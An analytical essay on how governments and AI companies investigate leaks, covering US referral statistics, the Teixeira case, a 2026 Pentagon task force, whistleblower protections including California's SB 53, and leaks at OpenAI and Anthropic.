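Between 2005 and 2009, US intelligence agencies sent the Justice Department 183 referrals about leaks of classified information. The FBI opened 26 investigations, some of them perhaps on its own initiative, and identified 14 suspects. At most one in seven referrals led to an investigation, but about half of the investigations identified a suspect.

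Convictions were much rarer. FBI Director Robert Mueller told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau had opened and closed 85 investigations of leaks to the media between September 2001 and February 2008, and that none had led to a prosecution. Another 21 were still open. It is unclear how he counted the Plame investigation, which had led to Lewis Libby's conviction for lying. In 1997, shortly before he became director of the CIA, George Tenet had told senators that the agency filed crimes reports on leaks every week and was "never successful in litigating one".

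Mueller's 106 cases are hard to reconcile with the 26 investigations of 2005 to 2009. Either the FBI opened most of the 106 before 2005 or the two counts used different definitions. If the numbers are comparable, the bureau went from opening about 20 cases a year in Reno's time to about five a year between 2005 and 2009.

The table gives the Justice Department's count of leak referrals from 2009 to September 2020, the latest month for which figures seem to be public. The figures up to 2015 come from the Federation of American Scientists and the later ones from The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation*. Both organisations obtained them through freedom of information requests.

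| Year | Referrals |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 |
| 2010 | 33 |
| 2011 | 41 |
| 2012 | 46 |
| 2013 | 55 |
| 2014 | 41 |
| 2015 | 18 |
| 2016 | 38 |
| 2017 | 120 |
| 2018 | 88 |
| 2019 | 71 |
| 2020 (first nine months) | 55 |

Prosecutors charged eight people with leaking classified information to the press during President Trump's first term, about as many as in President Obama's two terms. That is roughly one prosecution for every 40 referrals under either president. The comparison is rough because cases take years. The investigation of Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official, began under President George W. Bush and led to an indictment under Obama.

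### Why the counts say little about handoffs

Dividing the number of suspects by the number of referrals makes the FBI look less effective than it was, because many referrals were never requests for an investigation. In Reno's account, agencies wanted one in only about half of the cases they reported, and under the present tier rules an agency can file a report that recommends doing nothing.

The figures also have no comparison group. Testing whether handoffs help would require comparing referred leaks with similar ones that the agency kept. Agencies are likely to refer the leaks that did the most harm or that they could not solve themselves, so a low success rate among those cases might still be better than the agencies would have managed alone.

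In 2011, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper ordered agencies to pursue administrative investigations and penalties against leakers where appropriate. His general counsel, Robert Litt, explained the reasons to the Senate Intelligence Committee the next year. Leakers were hard to identify, a trial could confirm or reveal more secrets, and defendants could threaten to disclose classified information in court, a tactic known as "graymail". The Federation of American Scientists' *Punishing Leaks Through Administrative Channels* notes that the government did not disclose how many people it punished as a result. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether keeping cases inside an agency worked better than sending them to the FBI.

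Changes in the yearly number of referrals may reflect only how willing agencies were to refer leaks. In July 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder proposed that intelligence agencies deal with leaks internally where they could, and referrals fell to 18 in 2015. In 2017 they more than tripled from the year before, to 120. The CIA, whose new director Mike Pompeo had made leaks a priority, sent 75 of them. Over the previous ten years, the CIA had sent 93 per cent of its referrals in the year it opened a file on the leak. In 2017 the proportion was 41 per cent, which means that much of the rise came from files opened in earlier years.

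David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's media leak cases from late 2014 to early 2018, told The Intercept that the surge included a higher share of referrals too weak to merit an investigation. He also said the department had not changed its standards for opening cases. If he is right, the handoff filtered out weak cases in 2017, though reviewing them took prosecutors' time. But prosecutors will rarely learn of a strong case that an agency's leaders choose not to refer. The legal scholar David Pozen has argued that political appointees in many agencies have substantial control over which leaks they refer, which can give them an effective veto.

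The number of referrals also doesn't measure the size of a leak. On 6 June 2013, the day *The Guardian* published its first story from the documents that Edward Snowden took, the National Security Agency made two referrals, which count the same as two referrals about a single sentence in a newspaper.

The referral statistics are weakest on the armed forces because they omit cases that military units don't pass on. A senior Pentagon official told The Intercept that the military much prefers to keep leak investigations within its own justice system. The CIA made more than 64 per cent of the referrals between 2007 and 2019, and the National Security Agency another 15 per cent.

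### What Jack Teixeira's supervisors knew

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, a Massachusetts Air National Guard unit. FBI agents arrested him on 13 April 2023 for sharing classified information on Discord, an online chat platform. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) covers what went wrong in his unit. The inspector general left Teixeira's own motives and actions to the Justice Department's separate criminal investigation.

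Teixeira needed access to a Top Secret network to keep it working, but did not need to read the intelligence on it. The FBI estimated that he began posting secrets as early as February 2022. At first he allegedly posted rewritten text. Around January 2023, he started posting photographs of documents.

In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence reports and told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down. On 15 September, a member of the unit saw him reading intelligence again and copying something onto a sticky note. Colleagues told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had shredded it. His supervisor and another member of the unit recorded the incident in a memo and ordered him to stop looking for information he did not need.

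On 25 October, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer some himself, apparently using Top Secret reports. When leaders at the briefing asked about the classification, he said the information was secret but also available from "open sources", and they did not believe it was public. His superiors again ordered him to stop and wrote another memo. Neither memo went to the security officials who should have received it and who could have asked the information owner whether anyone had released the material.

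On 30 January 2023, a colleague again saw him viewing intelligence. The supervisor wrote a third memo, and more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the four incidents. After some discussion, the squadron gave security officials what the inspector general calls a "substantially minimized version" of its concerns, without the memos. The officials took no further action. Because security never received the case itself, this was a failure to hand off rather than a faulty handoff.

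The inspector general concluded that three people who understood their duty to report had intentionally failed to do so. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". But the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* says investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing anything. They did know that he kept reading reports he had no need to read.

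The inspector general found that if any of the three had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and alerted the appropriate authorities, which would have shortened the disclosures by several months. In the report's summary, the inspector general was more cautious, writing only that they "may have been reduced" by that much. The dates support the estimate, since a full report to security officials in September 2022 would have come about four months before the photographs began. It could not have prevented the earliest posts, which the FBI dated to months before anyone noticed his reading.

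Some of the unit's reluctance came from the slowness of other handoffs, which can encourage people to keep cases rather than pass them on. Teixeira was on federal duty, so his local commander had to coordinate any discipline with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland, which witnesses said took extra time. The inspector general thought that supervisors might therefore prefer a spoken warning or an informal memo, which left some airmen collecting memos without proper oversight.

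The unit also had not been told about some negative details from the background check for Teixeira's clearance. The details did not disqualify him, and the investigators did not routinely share such information with units. The inspector general thought the unit might have acted faster if it had known.

The pattern in the four incidents is easier to see after Teixeira's arrest than it was before. Many people in the wing believed that a Top Secret clearance entitled them to read anything on the network, and the unit encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings. A rule requiring a report on every curious technician would have produced many false alarms. The case for reporting Teixeira is much stronger from the second incident on, because he was taking notes and then kept disobeying direct orders.

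Reporting was only one of several weaknesses. Night-shift staff could print large numbers of documents without anyone noticing, because the unit had no controls on print jobs. Beginning in September 2023, Air National Guard leaders took disciplinary or other administrative action against 15 people, ranging in rank from sergeant to colonel. The wing's commander lost his post. The unit would probably not have reached such findings about its own commander, which is one reason to give that part of the case to an inspector general.

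### Working in sequence or together

In sequential referral, an organisation investigates first and hands a case over once it has found evidence for prosecutors. The Pentagon used this approach for leaks from the defence secretary's office in March 2025. In *Efforts to Combat Unauthorized Disclosures*, Kasper (2025), then the secretary's chief of staff, asked the under secretary for intelligence and security to help with an internal investigation that would end in a report to the secretary. Kasper expected to be told at once if investigators identified someone responsible, and that information would then go to criminal investigators.

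In a joint investigation, prosecutors receive information while the organisation is still gathering it. The task force that Hegseth announced with the Justice Department on 13 July 2026 is meant to work this way. The general counsel leads the Pentagon's part of the work and can pass what it collects straight to prosecutors. Staff must give its requests priority and answer them within 48 hours, according to NewscastStudio's *Hegseth institutes stricter leak investigation policies* (2026).

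This could fix the weakness that the Justice Department described in 2010. If prosecutors need a list of everyone who opened a document, a lawyer with authority over the whole department can demand it from several branches at once. In the Plame case, the CIA asked for an FBI investigation almost seven weeks after its first letter to the Justice Department. A two-day limit on each request could shorten this stage considerably, although the whole investigation would still take longer than two days. It might also save logs that a computer would otherwise overwrite.

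Two days may be too short for some requests. An office can export a print log in an afternoon, but finding everyone who heard about a document at a meeting takes longer. Staff under pressure may send an incomplete list and call it complete, and investigators who rely on it will then look for the source among the wrong people.

Joint work may also remove a useful filter. In the sequential procedure, the organisation first checks whether a story is accurate and whether the government had already released the information. It is unclear how much of this checking the general counsel must complete before passing information to prosecutors. If the task force skips these checks, weak referrals could rise again, as they did in 2017 at a time of pressure from the White House.

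Even in a joint investigation, prosecutors cannot safely use answers that the Pentagon compels an employee to give. Records of who opened a document do not raise that problem, so a careful joint team would share them immediately but get prosecutors' agreement before anyone questions a suspect.

The general counsel is also a doubtful choice to investigate leaks that may involve the secretary's staff, because the counsel's office advises the secretary and works for him. When the inspector general examined Hegseth's use of Signal, a Pentagon lawyer defended Hegseth's position on several points. If evidence in a new case pointed to the secretary's office, an inspector general would be a more credible lead investigator, even if the work took longer.

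### The dispute over the task force

Hegseth's main argument is speed. Salinas, in *Pete Hegseth Reveals What’s Coming For Government Leakers*, reports that he considers it critical to give the Justice Department and the FBI information they can act on soon after a leak. He said leaks could endanger troops and compromise operations. The administration has cited several examples, including 2026 reports that an American airman was missing in Iran after his aircraft went down. President Trump said those reports alerted Iran to the airman's presence and made the rescue harder. The airman was eventually rescued, but Trump's claim about what Iran knew beforehand would be difficult to check from outside the government.

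Fox 5 DC's *Federal task force created to target leaks to news media* (2026) lists other leaks that the administration has identified, including the personal details of about 4,500 immigration enforcement staff. That disclosure could put people at risk, but it differs from a story about military planning, and the defence department's general counsel could probably do little to help find its source.

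Press-freedom advocates object mainly to how the government treats reporters when it looks for their sources. Three days before Hegseth's announcement, the Justice Department subpoenaed four *New York Times* journalists who had reported on security concerns about the president's new aircraft. Federal agents delivered some of the subpoenas to the reporters' homes. The newspaper's lawyer, David McCraw, said this should shock anyone who believes in press freedom. Adam Steinbaugh of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, said that calling reporters before grand juries "sends a chilling message to journalists and whistleblowers alike", IBTimes UK reports. The Justice Department replied that it was targeting the people who leaked classified information, not reporters.

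The department issued the subpoenas before the announcement, so they are not evidence of what the task force would do. In principle, better access to the Pentagon's records could make reporters' testimony less necessary. But the objection has some force even if the task force never subpoenas anyone. Officials who know that prosecutors can see their records within days may stop talking to reporters about matters that are embarrassing but not secret. Hegseth has also spoken of protecting "sensitive" information, a broader category than classified information. The government's reply about targets does not address the risk that officials will stop talking.

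### Polygraphs on the Joint Staff

In August 2026, the Pentagon gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the officers and civilians who support the country's most senior military advisers. Investigators were looking for the sources of reports that the war with Iran had depleted American weapons stockpiles. They asked whether staff had given journalists unauthorised information, including about the munitions shortage, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, which followed a report in *The New York Times*. It is unclear whether the new task force ordered the tests.

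The Pentagon would not comment on the investigation but said it takes all leaks of classified national security information extremely seriously. *The New York Times* called polygraph tests of senior military officials on this scale unprecedented in modern history, and thought the Pentagon meant them partly as a deterrent. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth targets news outlets, leakers* (2026), a running account by a Freedom of the Press Foundation project, cites CBS News as reporting that nobody failed the tests.

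A polygraph measures physical reactions such as pulse and breathing, which can change because a person is lying or is frightened of the test. If the test wrongly failed one truthful person in ten, about five of the 50 would have failed even if none of them had leaked. None did, which suggests that either the test was unusually good at recognising truthful people or the examiners required strong reactions before failing anyone. A high threshold protects innocent staff but also lets more liars pass, so the results do not establish that the source was outside this group.

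Under the Pentagon's guidelines, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker describes them, investigators should not begin a counterintelligence case with a polygraph. They must first interview the person and have reason to believe that he or she was involved or knows something relevant. They must also have pursued other lines of inquiry as thoroughly as possible and concluded that the test is essential. Investigators could meet those conditions more easily for 50 people who had all seen the same closely held figures than for 50 who had in common only that they worked on the Joint Staff.

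Random screening is a separate practice. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* reported a plan to require nondisclosure agreements and random polygraph tests for an estimated 5,000 people in the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Random tests may deter some leaks, but they don't show who had access to a particular document. They are also a poor substitute for logs when a specific leak occurs, because an examiner who knows what each person opened can ask much more precise questions.

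The source also learns from a mass test that an investigation is under way. Intelligence agencies that want an internal investigation must not give a suspect a polygraph while they wait for the Justice Department, and the same caution makes sense in a joint case. Prosecutors who work alongside the internal investigators could at least object before the tests begin.

### The first four months

As of 10 November 2026, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's account of Hegseth's measures listed no charge arising from the task force. Federal prosecutors brought two prominent leak cases in October, but neither seems to have come from the task force.

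On 5 October, prosecutors charged James Comey, the former FBI director, over a leak to *The New York Times* ten years earlier. His lawyers say he is innocent and want the court to dismiss the case, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). A two-day deadline for Pentagon records would have little bearing on a case about an FBI official and a decade-old leak.

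The other case is against Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor who allegedly passed secrets to a journalist he was dating. The FBI arrested him on 23 October, and JNS's *CIA contractor charged with leaking secrets about Israel to journalist girlfriend* reports that the arrest followed a CIA referral. An FBI affidavit alleges that he opened five classified reports that he did not need for his work. If the allegation is right, the CIA's records helped to narrow the search, as most referrals before 2010 did not. An ordinary referral can therefore still lead to an arrest when the agency keeps good logs and sends them on.

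The lack of charges so far is weak evidence against the task force, given how long the Cartwright case took. Two figures would give an earlier indication of whether it works. One is the share of Pentagon referrals that reach prosecutors with a complete list of the people who had access, and the other is the number of days each list took to compile. The two departments could publish both without naming a suspect or revealing a secret.

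## When the source may be a whistleblower

Good access records can lead investigators to an employee who was reporting a crime as quickly as to a spy or a careless clerk. Before anyone looks for the source of a leak, the organisation needs to check whether the source may have made a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing for which the law prohibits retaliation. It also needs to check whether the complaint is about the unit that would run the search.

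These checks come first because revealing a source's name can't be undone. A manager who learns which engineer complained about him may pass her over for promotion two years later and give another reason. Even if he treats her fairly, he will find that hard to prove.

Since the source is still unknown, whoever makes the check has to work from the leaked passages and the people who received them. When a document appears in a newspaper, the employee who disclosed it may have lawfully sent it to a congressional committee, where somebody passed it to a reporter. If investigators looking for an unprotected leaker traced the document back to her, they would expose a whistleblower the law protects.

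The table sets out who may lawfully receive a report of wrongdoing, subject to conditions that vary from law to law.

| Subject of the report | Who may receive it | Does the protection cover the press? |
|---|---|---|
| US classified information | Inspectors general, and the congressional intelligence committees through a set procedure | No |
| Unclassified US government information | Generally anyone | Usually, unless a statute forbids the disclosure |
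| A company's trade secrets, under US law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | No |
| A possible breach of US securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No |
| Catastrophic risk at an AI developer, under California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | No |
| A breach of the EU's AI Act | The employer's reporting channel, national authorities and EU bodies | In limited circumstances |

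### Reports about government secrets

An American intelligence officer can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law or a false statement to Congress, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If it does not, the officer may approach the committees directly, but must first give notice through the inspector general and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

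A 2012 US presidential directive, PPD-19, bars agencies from retaliating against people who report through official channels, including by withdrawing their security clearances. Inspectors general may not reveal a complainant's identity without consent unless they find disclosure unavoidable.

ODNI's leak directive leaves these protections intact, but none of its eleven questions covers whether the leaked passage reveals wrongdoing. The agency's lawyers or its oversight and compliance officer could raise the point during the preliminary inquiry, but the directive doesn't require them to.

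The procedure is weakest when a complaint concerns the people who administer it. In August 2019, an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, consulted the Justice Department, which advised that he did not have to send it to Congress. The complaint described the attorney general, who heads that department, as apparently involved. Congress received it in late September, after the dispute had become public, and the president then demanded to meet his accuser.

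No US whistleblower law protects an employee who gives classified information to a reporter, but the law can protect one who discloses unclassified information. In 2003, Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was cancelling missions on overnight flights. The agency later dismissed him because its regulations prohibited the disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015 because only a statute, not an agency's own regulation, could remove his protection. A civilian agency therefore shouldn't assume that an employee who called a newspaper did anything wrong.

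### Reports about company secrets

A company can sue an employee who reveals a trade secret, which is valuable information that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and unpublished training methods would usually qualify. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016, a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings under seal, which the public cannot read, including those in an employee's own lawsuit over retaliation.

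This immunity might not cover an engineer who considers her employer's safety testing reckless but lawful. It does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the secret, and it may not end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016, a federal court in Massachusetts let the insurer Unum continue its case against Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer, because the court could not yet tell whether he met the conditions for immunity.

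The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact its staff about a possible securities violation. This rule, 21F-17, covers private as well as listed companies, and a leak inquiry can break it. In 2015, the SEC fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed the interview without the legal department's permission. The SEC did so even though it knew of no one the statement had silenced. A leak investigator who tells staff to keep an interview confidential should therefore add an explicit exception for regulators.

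California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the largest AI models only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. These incidents include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

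The act also requires the largest developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates. The developers must share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, but need not share them with anyone accused in them. Other employees depend mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which covers violations of law but not dangers that are legal.

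The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and keep a whistleblower's identity from everyone except the staff authorised to handle reports. A European company that searched its email to learn who had used the channel would risk a penalty.

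The directive protects people who go public if they have already reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time. It also protects them if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it, for example because the authority is colluding with the company. An employee in San Francisco may find it hard to rely on this protection, because member states apply it through their own laws and courts.

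American law gives less protection to employees who talk to reporters about company secrets. Labour law protects most private-sector employees who speak out together about pay or working conditions, even to the press. But an AI researcher who gives a newspaper the results of a failed safety test usually has no such protection, even if the law would have protected the researcher for sending the same results to the attorney general.

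### The 2024 dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what either man had leaked. According to Silicon UK's summary of the report, the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner worked on safety and was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November.

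In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. NDTV quoted him as saying, "That's the leak." He denied that the document contained sensitive information.

He also said that the human resources department had earlier given him a formal warning after he raised concerns about the company's security with its board. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that OpenAI told him those concerns were a reason for the dismissal. He said a lawyer had also questioned him about his views on AI progress and his team's loyalty to the company.

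OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told *The New York Times* that the dismissal was unrelated to his security memo, Digital Trends reports. CryptoSlate quotes a longer version of her reply, in which she said the company appreciated his concerns but disagreed with many of his claims, including his description of a security incident that the company had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined". In that early 2023 incident, a hacker read employees' discussions in an internal forum and stole details of the company's technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

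Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the document and the investigation's findings. But the two accounts of what he did conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different disclosures. He shared the memo with the company's own board and the brainstorming document with people outside the company. OpenAI could have had a valid complaint about the document and still have punished him more harshly because of the memo.

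SB 53 now has a test for such mixed motives. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The memo might have qualified as a protected report if the act had covered Aschenbrenner's job and he had reasonably linked weak security to a catastrophic risk. The act would not have protected him for sharing the document.

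The alleged leak also raised the question of whether the document could be shared outside the company. If OpenAI allowed safety researchers to seek outside comments on drafts, the three recipients may have been a proper audience for most of it. The document's information owner could have said which lines, if any, were confidential. If the lawyer asked about loyalty, as Aschenbrenner describes, those questions could not have established which lines were confidential, and they would have made the inquiry look like a response to his complaints.

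The commentator Zvi discussed the dismissal in *OpenAI #8*, alongside an open letter by current and former employees of leading AI companies. They called for a way for employees to act if those companies endanger safety. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. SB 53 closes part of that gap, but only for the employees it covers.

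### Searching staff messages with an AI model

In February 2026, The Information reported, again citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was using a "special version" of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team feeds published articles about the company's internal affairs into the system, which has access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information, lists who had access to them and suggests possible sources.

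It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and the company seems not to have replied publicly to the report.

Such a tool could quickly produce the list of people with access that was missing from most US leak referrals before 2010. It also makes a broad search so easy that people may not consider whether they should run one. A security officer who had to read messages by hand would need a good reason to choose particular people out of 3,000. A model can search everyone's messages, and may find an employee's draft letter to a regulator or her correspondence with a lawyer in the process.

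Investigators also need to check the suggestions against the underlying records. An employee may have had access to a channel and never opened it, and the real source may have heard the news in conversation. If a reporter paraphrased a document, the model may match the article to another file on the same subject. The model also cannot reliably determine from an article whether the source first went to a regulator. Investigators could reduce these problems by entering only the passages the information owner has confirmed as accurate, confidential and unreleased.

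The leaks most likely to prompt a search for the source may well be those that raise safety concerns. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, covers 30 cases in which insiders at AI companies spoke anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026. Sixteen concerned AI safety, and in most of those the information became public mainly through the press. This suggests that many people with safety concerns go to the press, the route that US law protects least. The figures don't establish which route insiders prefer, because the group chose the cases and confidential reports to regulators are hard to count. A company may decide not to look for such a source even when the law would allow it.

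### Who decides whether to look

Someone who doesn't answer to the managers embarrassed by the leak should decide whether to look for the source. In a US agency, this could be the inspector general. In a company, it could be an outside lawyer who reports to independent directors, as long as the complaint isn't about those directors.

A company's legal department is not always independent enough to investigate a leak. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 200-page Meta document that permitted chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". The source was an anonymous employee. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. AIWI notes that Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the document. If the legal department had led a leak inquiry, it would have been looking for the person who exposed its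 own decision.

The reviewer reads the leaked passages, considers what wrongdoing they might reveal and finds out who received them. It helps to know whether anyone has complained about the same matter through the internal reporting channel. Only the reviewer should see those complaints, because they could reveal the source to investigators before anyone has approved a search.

If the reviewer approves a search, investigators should start with the narrowest useful records, such as a log of who opened the leaked file in the two weeks before publication. They should exclude messages to lawyers, regulators and the reporting channel, and ask for separate permission to read anyone's messages. They should give any names to the reviewer before telling a manager.

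Before the search begins, the investigators should also record why they need to identify the source, what harm the leak caused, why the disclosure appears to be unprotected and which records they will use. If the employee later alleges retaliation, a court can compare these dated reasons with what the company did. Reasons written after the dismissal would carry less weight, as did Hegseth's explanation, which he wrote four months after the Signal messages.

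Most of the urgent work after a leak can be done without identifying the source, so a review need not delay it, even if security staff object that a review wastes time in an emergency. Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI company skipped a safety test and prints a photograph of an internal memo with a server password visible in one corner. The security team can change the password within minutes and check whether anyone has used it. Meanwhile, the reviewer reads the memo and finds that the head of security, who would have directed any search for the source, cancelled the test.

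The objection is stronger when the source may still be copying files, because containing the leak then includes finding that person. The reviewer must be reachable at night and able to approve a narrow search within about an hour. Until the reviewer decides, the company can suspend copying rights for everyone who has them, which stops the copying without accusing anyone.

Stolen model weights are likely to be easier for the reviewer to judge than a leaked memo. A regulator can usually assess a safety complaint from test results and internal messages, so an employee who copies a full set of weights to a private computer will find it hard to justify the copy as part of a report. If the employee has also written to the attorney general, the company can investigate the copying but should keep the letter out of the inquiry.

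## Sorting and assigning exposures at AI companies

A reviewer can judge a leaked company file quickly only if somebody has already decided how sensitive it is. In government, the rules on classified information largely determine this. A company that handles no government secrets has no legally defined levels of secrecy and no original classification authority, so it has to create its own equivalents through internal policies, employment contracts and confidentiality agreements. The three questions used to sort a government leak still apply, but reviewers answer them using these private rules.

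To decide whether material needs protection, a company can borrow a test from Executive Order 13526, which governs classification in the US government, and ask the information owner to describe the damage that disclosure would do. It should separate damage to customers and the public from damage to its own reputation. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but a company can mark an embarrassing memo "confidential". If it routed cases by that label alone, an unflattering email could get the same response as stolen model weights.

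Companies also have less time to act than governments because a trade secret, unlike classified information, generally loses its legal protection once it becomes widely known. A company that takes down an exposed file within an hour may keep protection that it could lose if it first took a week to choose an investigator.

Releasability is often harder to check at a company because so many teams share information with outsiders. Researchers post papers, engineers share code, and sales staff brief customers under confidentiality agreements. Selected testers may get an early version of a model that they can use but not pass on. Finding a file on the company's own website doesn't prove that anyone approved its release, because a web server will deliver a file whether or not it was approved.

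A company's authority to investigate comes mostly from ownership and contract. It can search its own servers, question its own staff and, if the contract allows, demand records from a supplier. It needs a court's help to make a stranger who downloaded a file give it back.

### Six kinds of material

AI companies have published little about who handles which exposure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, names model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets. It describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents.

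In the table below, "documented" marks what a company has published or is known to have done. All other entries are inferences from government practice.

| Material | Main harm | Can the company undo it? | Who decides on release? | Lead unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Outsiders can run the model without the company's safeguards | No, once someone has a full copy | The chief executive or board; OpenAI's controls on access include approval by several people (documented) | Security |
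| Training and product code | Competitors learn methods, and attackers can look for weaknesses | Rarely, once copies spread; Anthropic has used copyright notices against copies (documented) | The head of the team that wrote it | Security, with lawyers pursuing the copies |
| Details of an unreleased model | Competitors and investors learn the company's plans early | No, but most of the harm ends at launch | The head of product | Communications, once security has closed the access |
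| Safety findings | Some findings could help people misuse a model | No, though the company can sometimes fix the fault | Safety and alignment staff, for model misbehaviour at OpenAI (documented) | The safety team for the content; an independent reviewer for any search for the source |
| Customer data | Customers lose privacy or their own secrets | No, though changing passwords can limit the harm | The customer | Security, with privacy lawyers |
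| Access to a model without a copy | Unapproved people use its abilities | Partly: the company can cut off access but not recall the answers | The executive who approves users; Anthropic restricted one model to about 40 firms (documented) | Security, with any supplier involved |

Weights come first because a company can change a stolen password, but replacing the public version of a model has no effect on a stolen copy. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for regulating advanced AI begins its definition of a "critical safety incident" with the unauthorised removal of a model's weights, and does not require proof of harm. OpenAI's controls on weights also include detailed logging, which should give investigators a short list of people to start with.

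An AI company holds its customers' data but doesn't own it, much as the Pentagon holds allies' secrets. A product manager may think a leaked set of customer questions is harmless, but the customer might see that they point to an unannounced merger.

Two units need to handle leaks of safety findings. The safety team can tell whether a leaked test result would help someone build a weapon, but a second unit is needed because members of the safety team may be among the possible sources, and some of them may have been trying to report a danger.

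### The public file store

A single exposure can contain several kinds of material. On Thursday 26 March 2026, *Fortune* told Anthropic that outsiders could access unpublished files stored behind its website. *Fortune* reporter Beatrice Nolan had identified the data. According to Quartz, Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge assessed it at the magazine's request. Pauwels counted nearly 3,000 files that had not appeared on the company's public pages.

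The files were in a content management system (CMS), the software used to store and publish web pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reports that the system made every upload public unless someone set it to private. Anthropic removed public access the same day and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". It described the files as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. The company seems to have investigated the cause itself.

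The files included drafts announcing a new model, called Claude Mythos in one version and Capybara in another. The drafts described it as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities and outlined a slow, cautious release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing such a model and called it a "step change".

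The company labelled the exposure by its cause, which doesn't determine who should deal with each file. Many of the files were discarded logos and banners that nobody needed to protect. The model's details belonged with product and communications staff, who had to decide what to confirm. Another document was about a private retreat in Britain for the heads of large European companies, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend. Whoever was protecting the guests needed to see that document immediately. One image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave, which was a matter for human resources. A web team that treated the whole case as a wrong setting would have had little reason to contact any of these people.

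Although nobody had broken in, security staff also had to check whether anyone had found the files before *Fortune* did. Anyone who knew how to query the system could have, and the best way to find out is to read the access logs, if the system kept them.

Anthropic's confirmation of the model would have broken the Pentagon's rule against confirming leaked information. But the company had good reason to confirm it, because it was entitled to release its own product news and silence would have protected little once a reporter had the drafts. Its description of the files as content "considered for publication" is a less persuasive reason not to worry. A draft isn't releasable until someone approves it, and Anthropic had planned to control the timing of this announcement because the model could find security flaws.

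### The Claude Code release

On 31 March, five days after *Fortune*'s call, Anthropic released a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, that exposed the tool's source code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly noticed a file in the release that pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, and programmers copied it across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

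Anthropic called this a "release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

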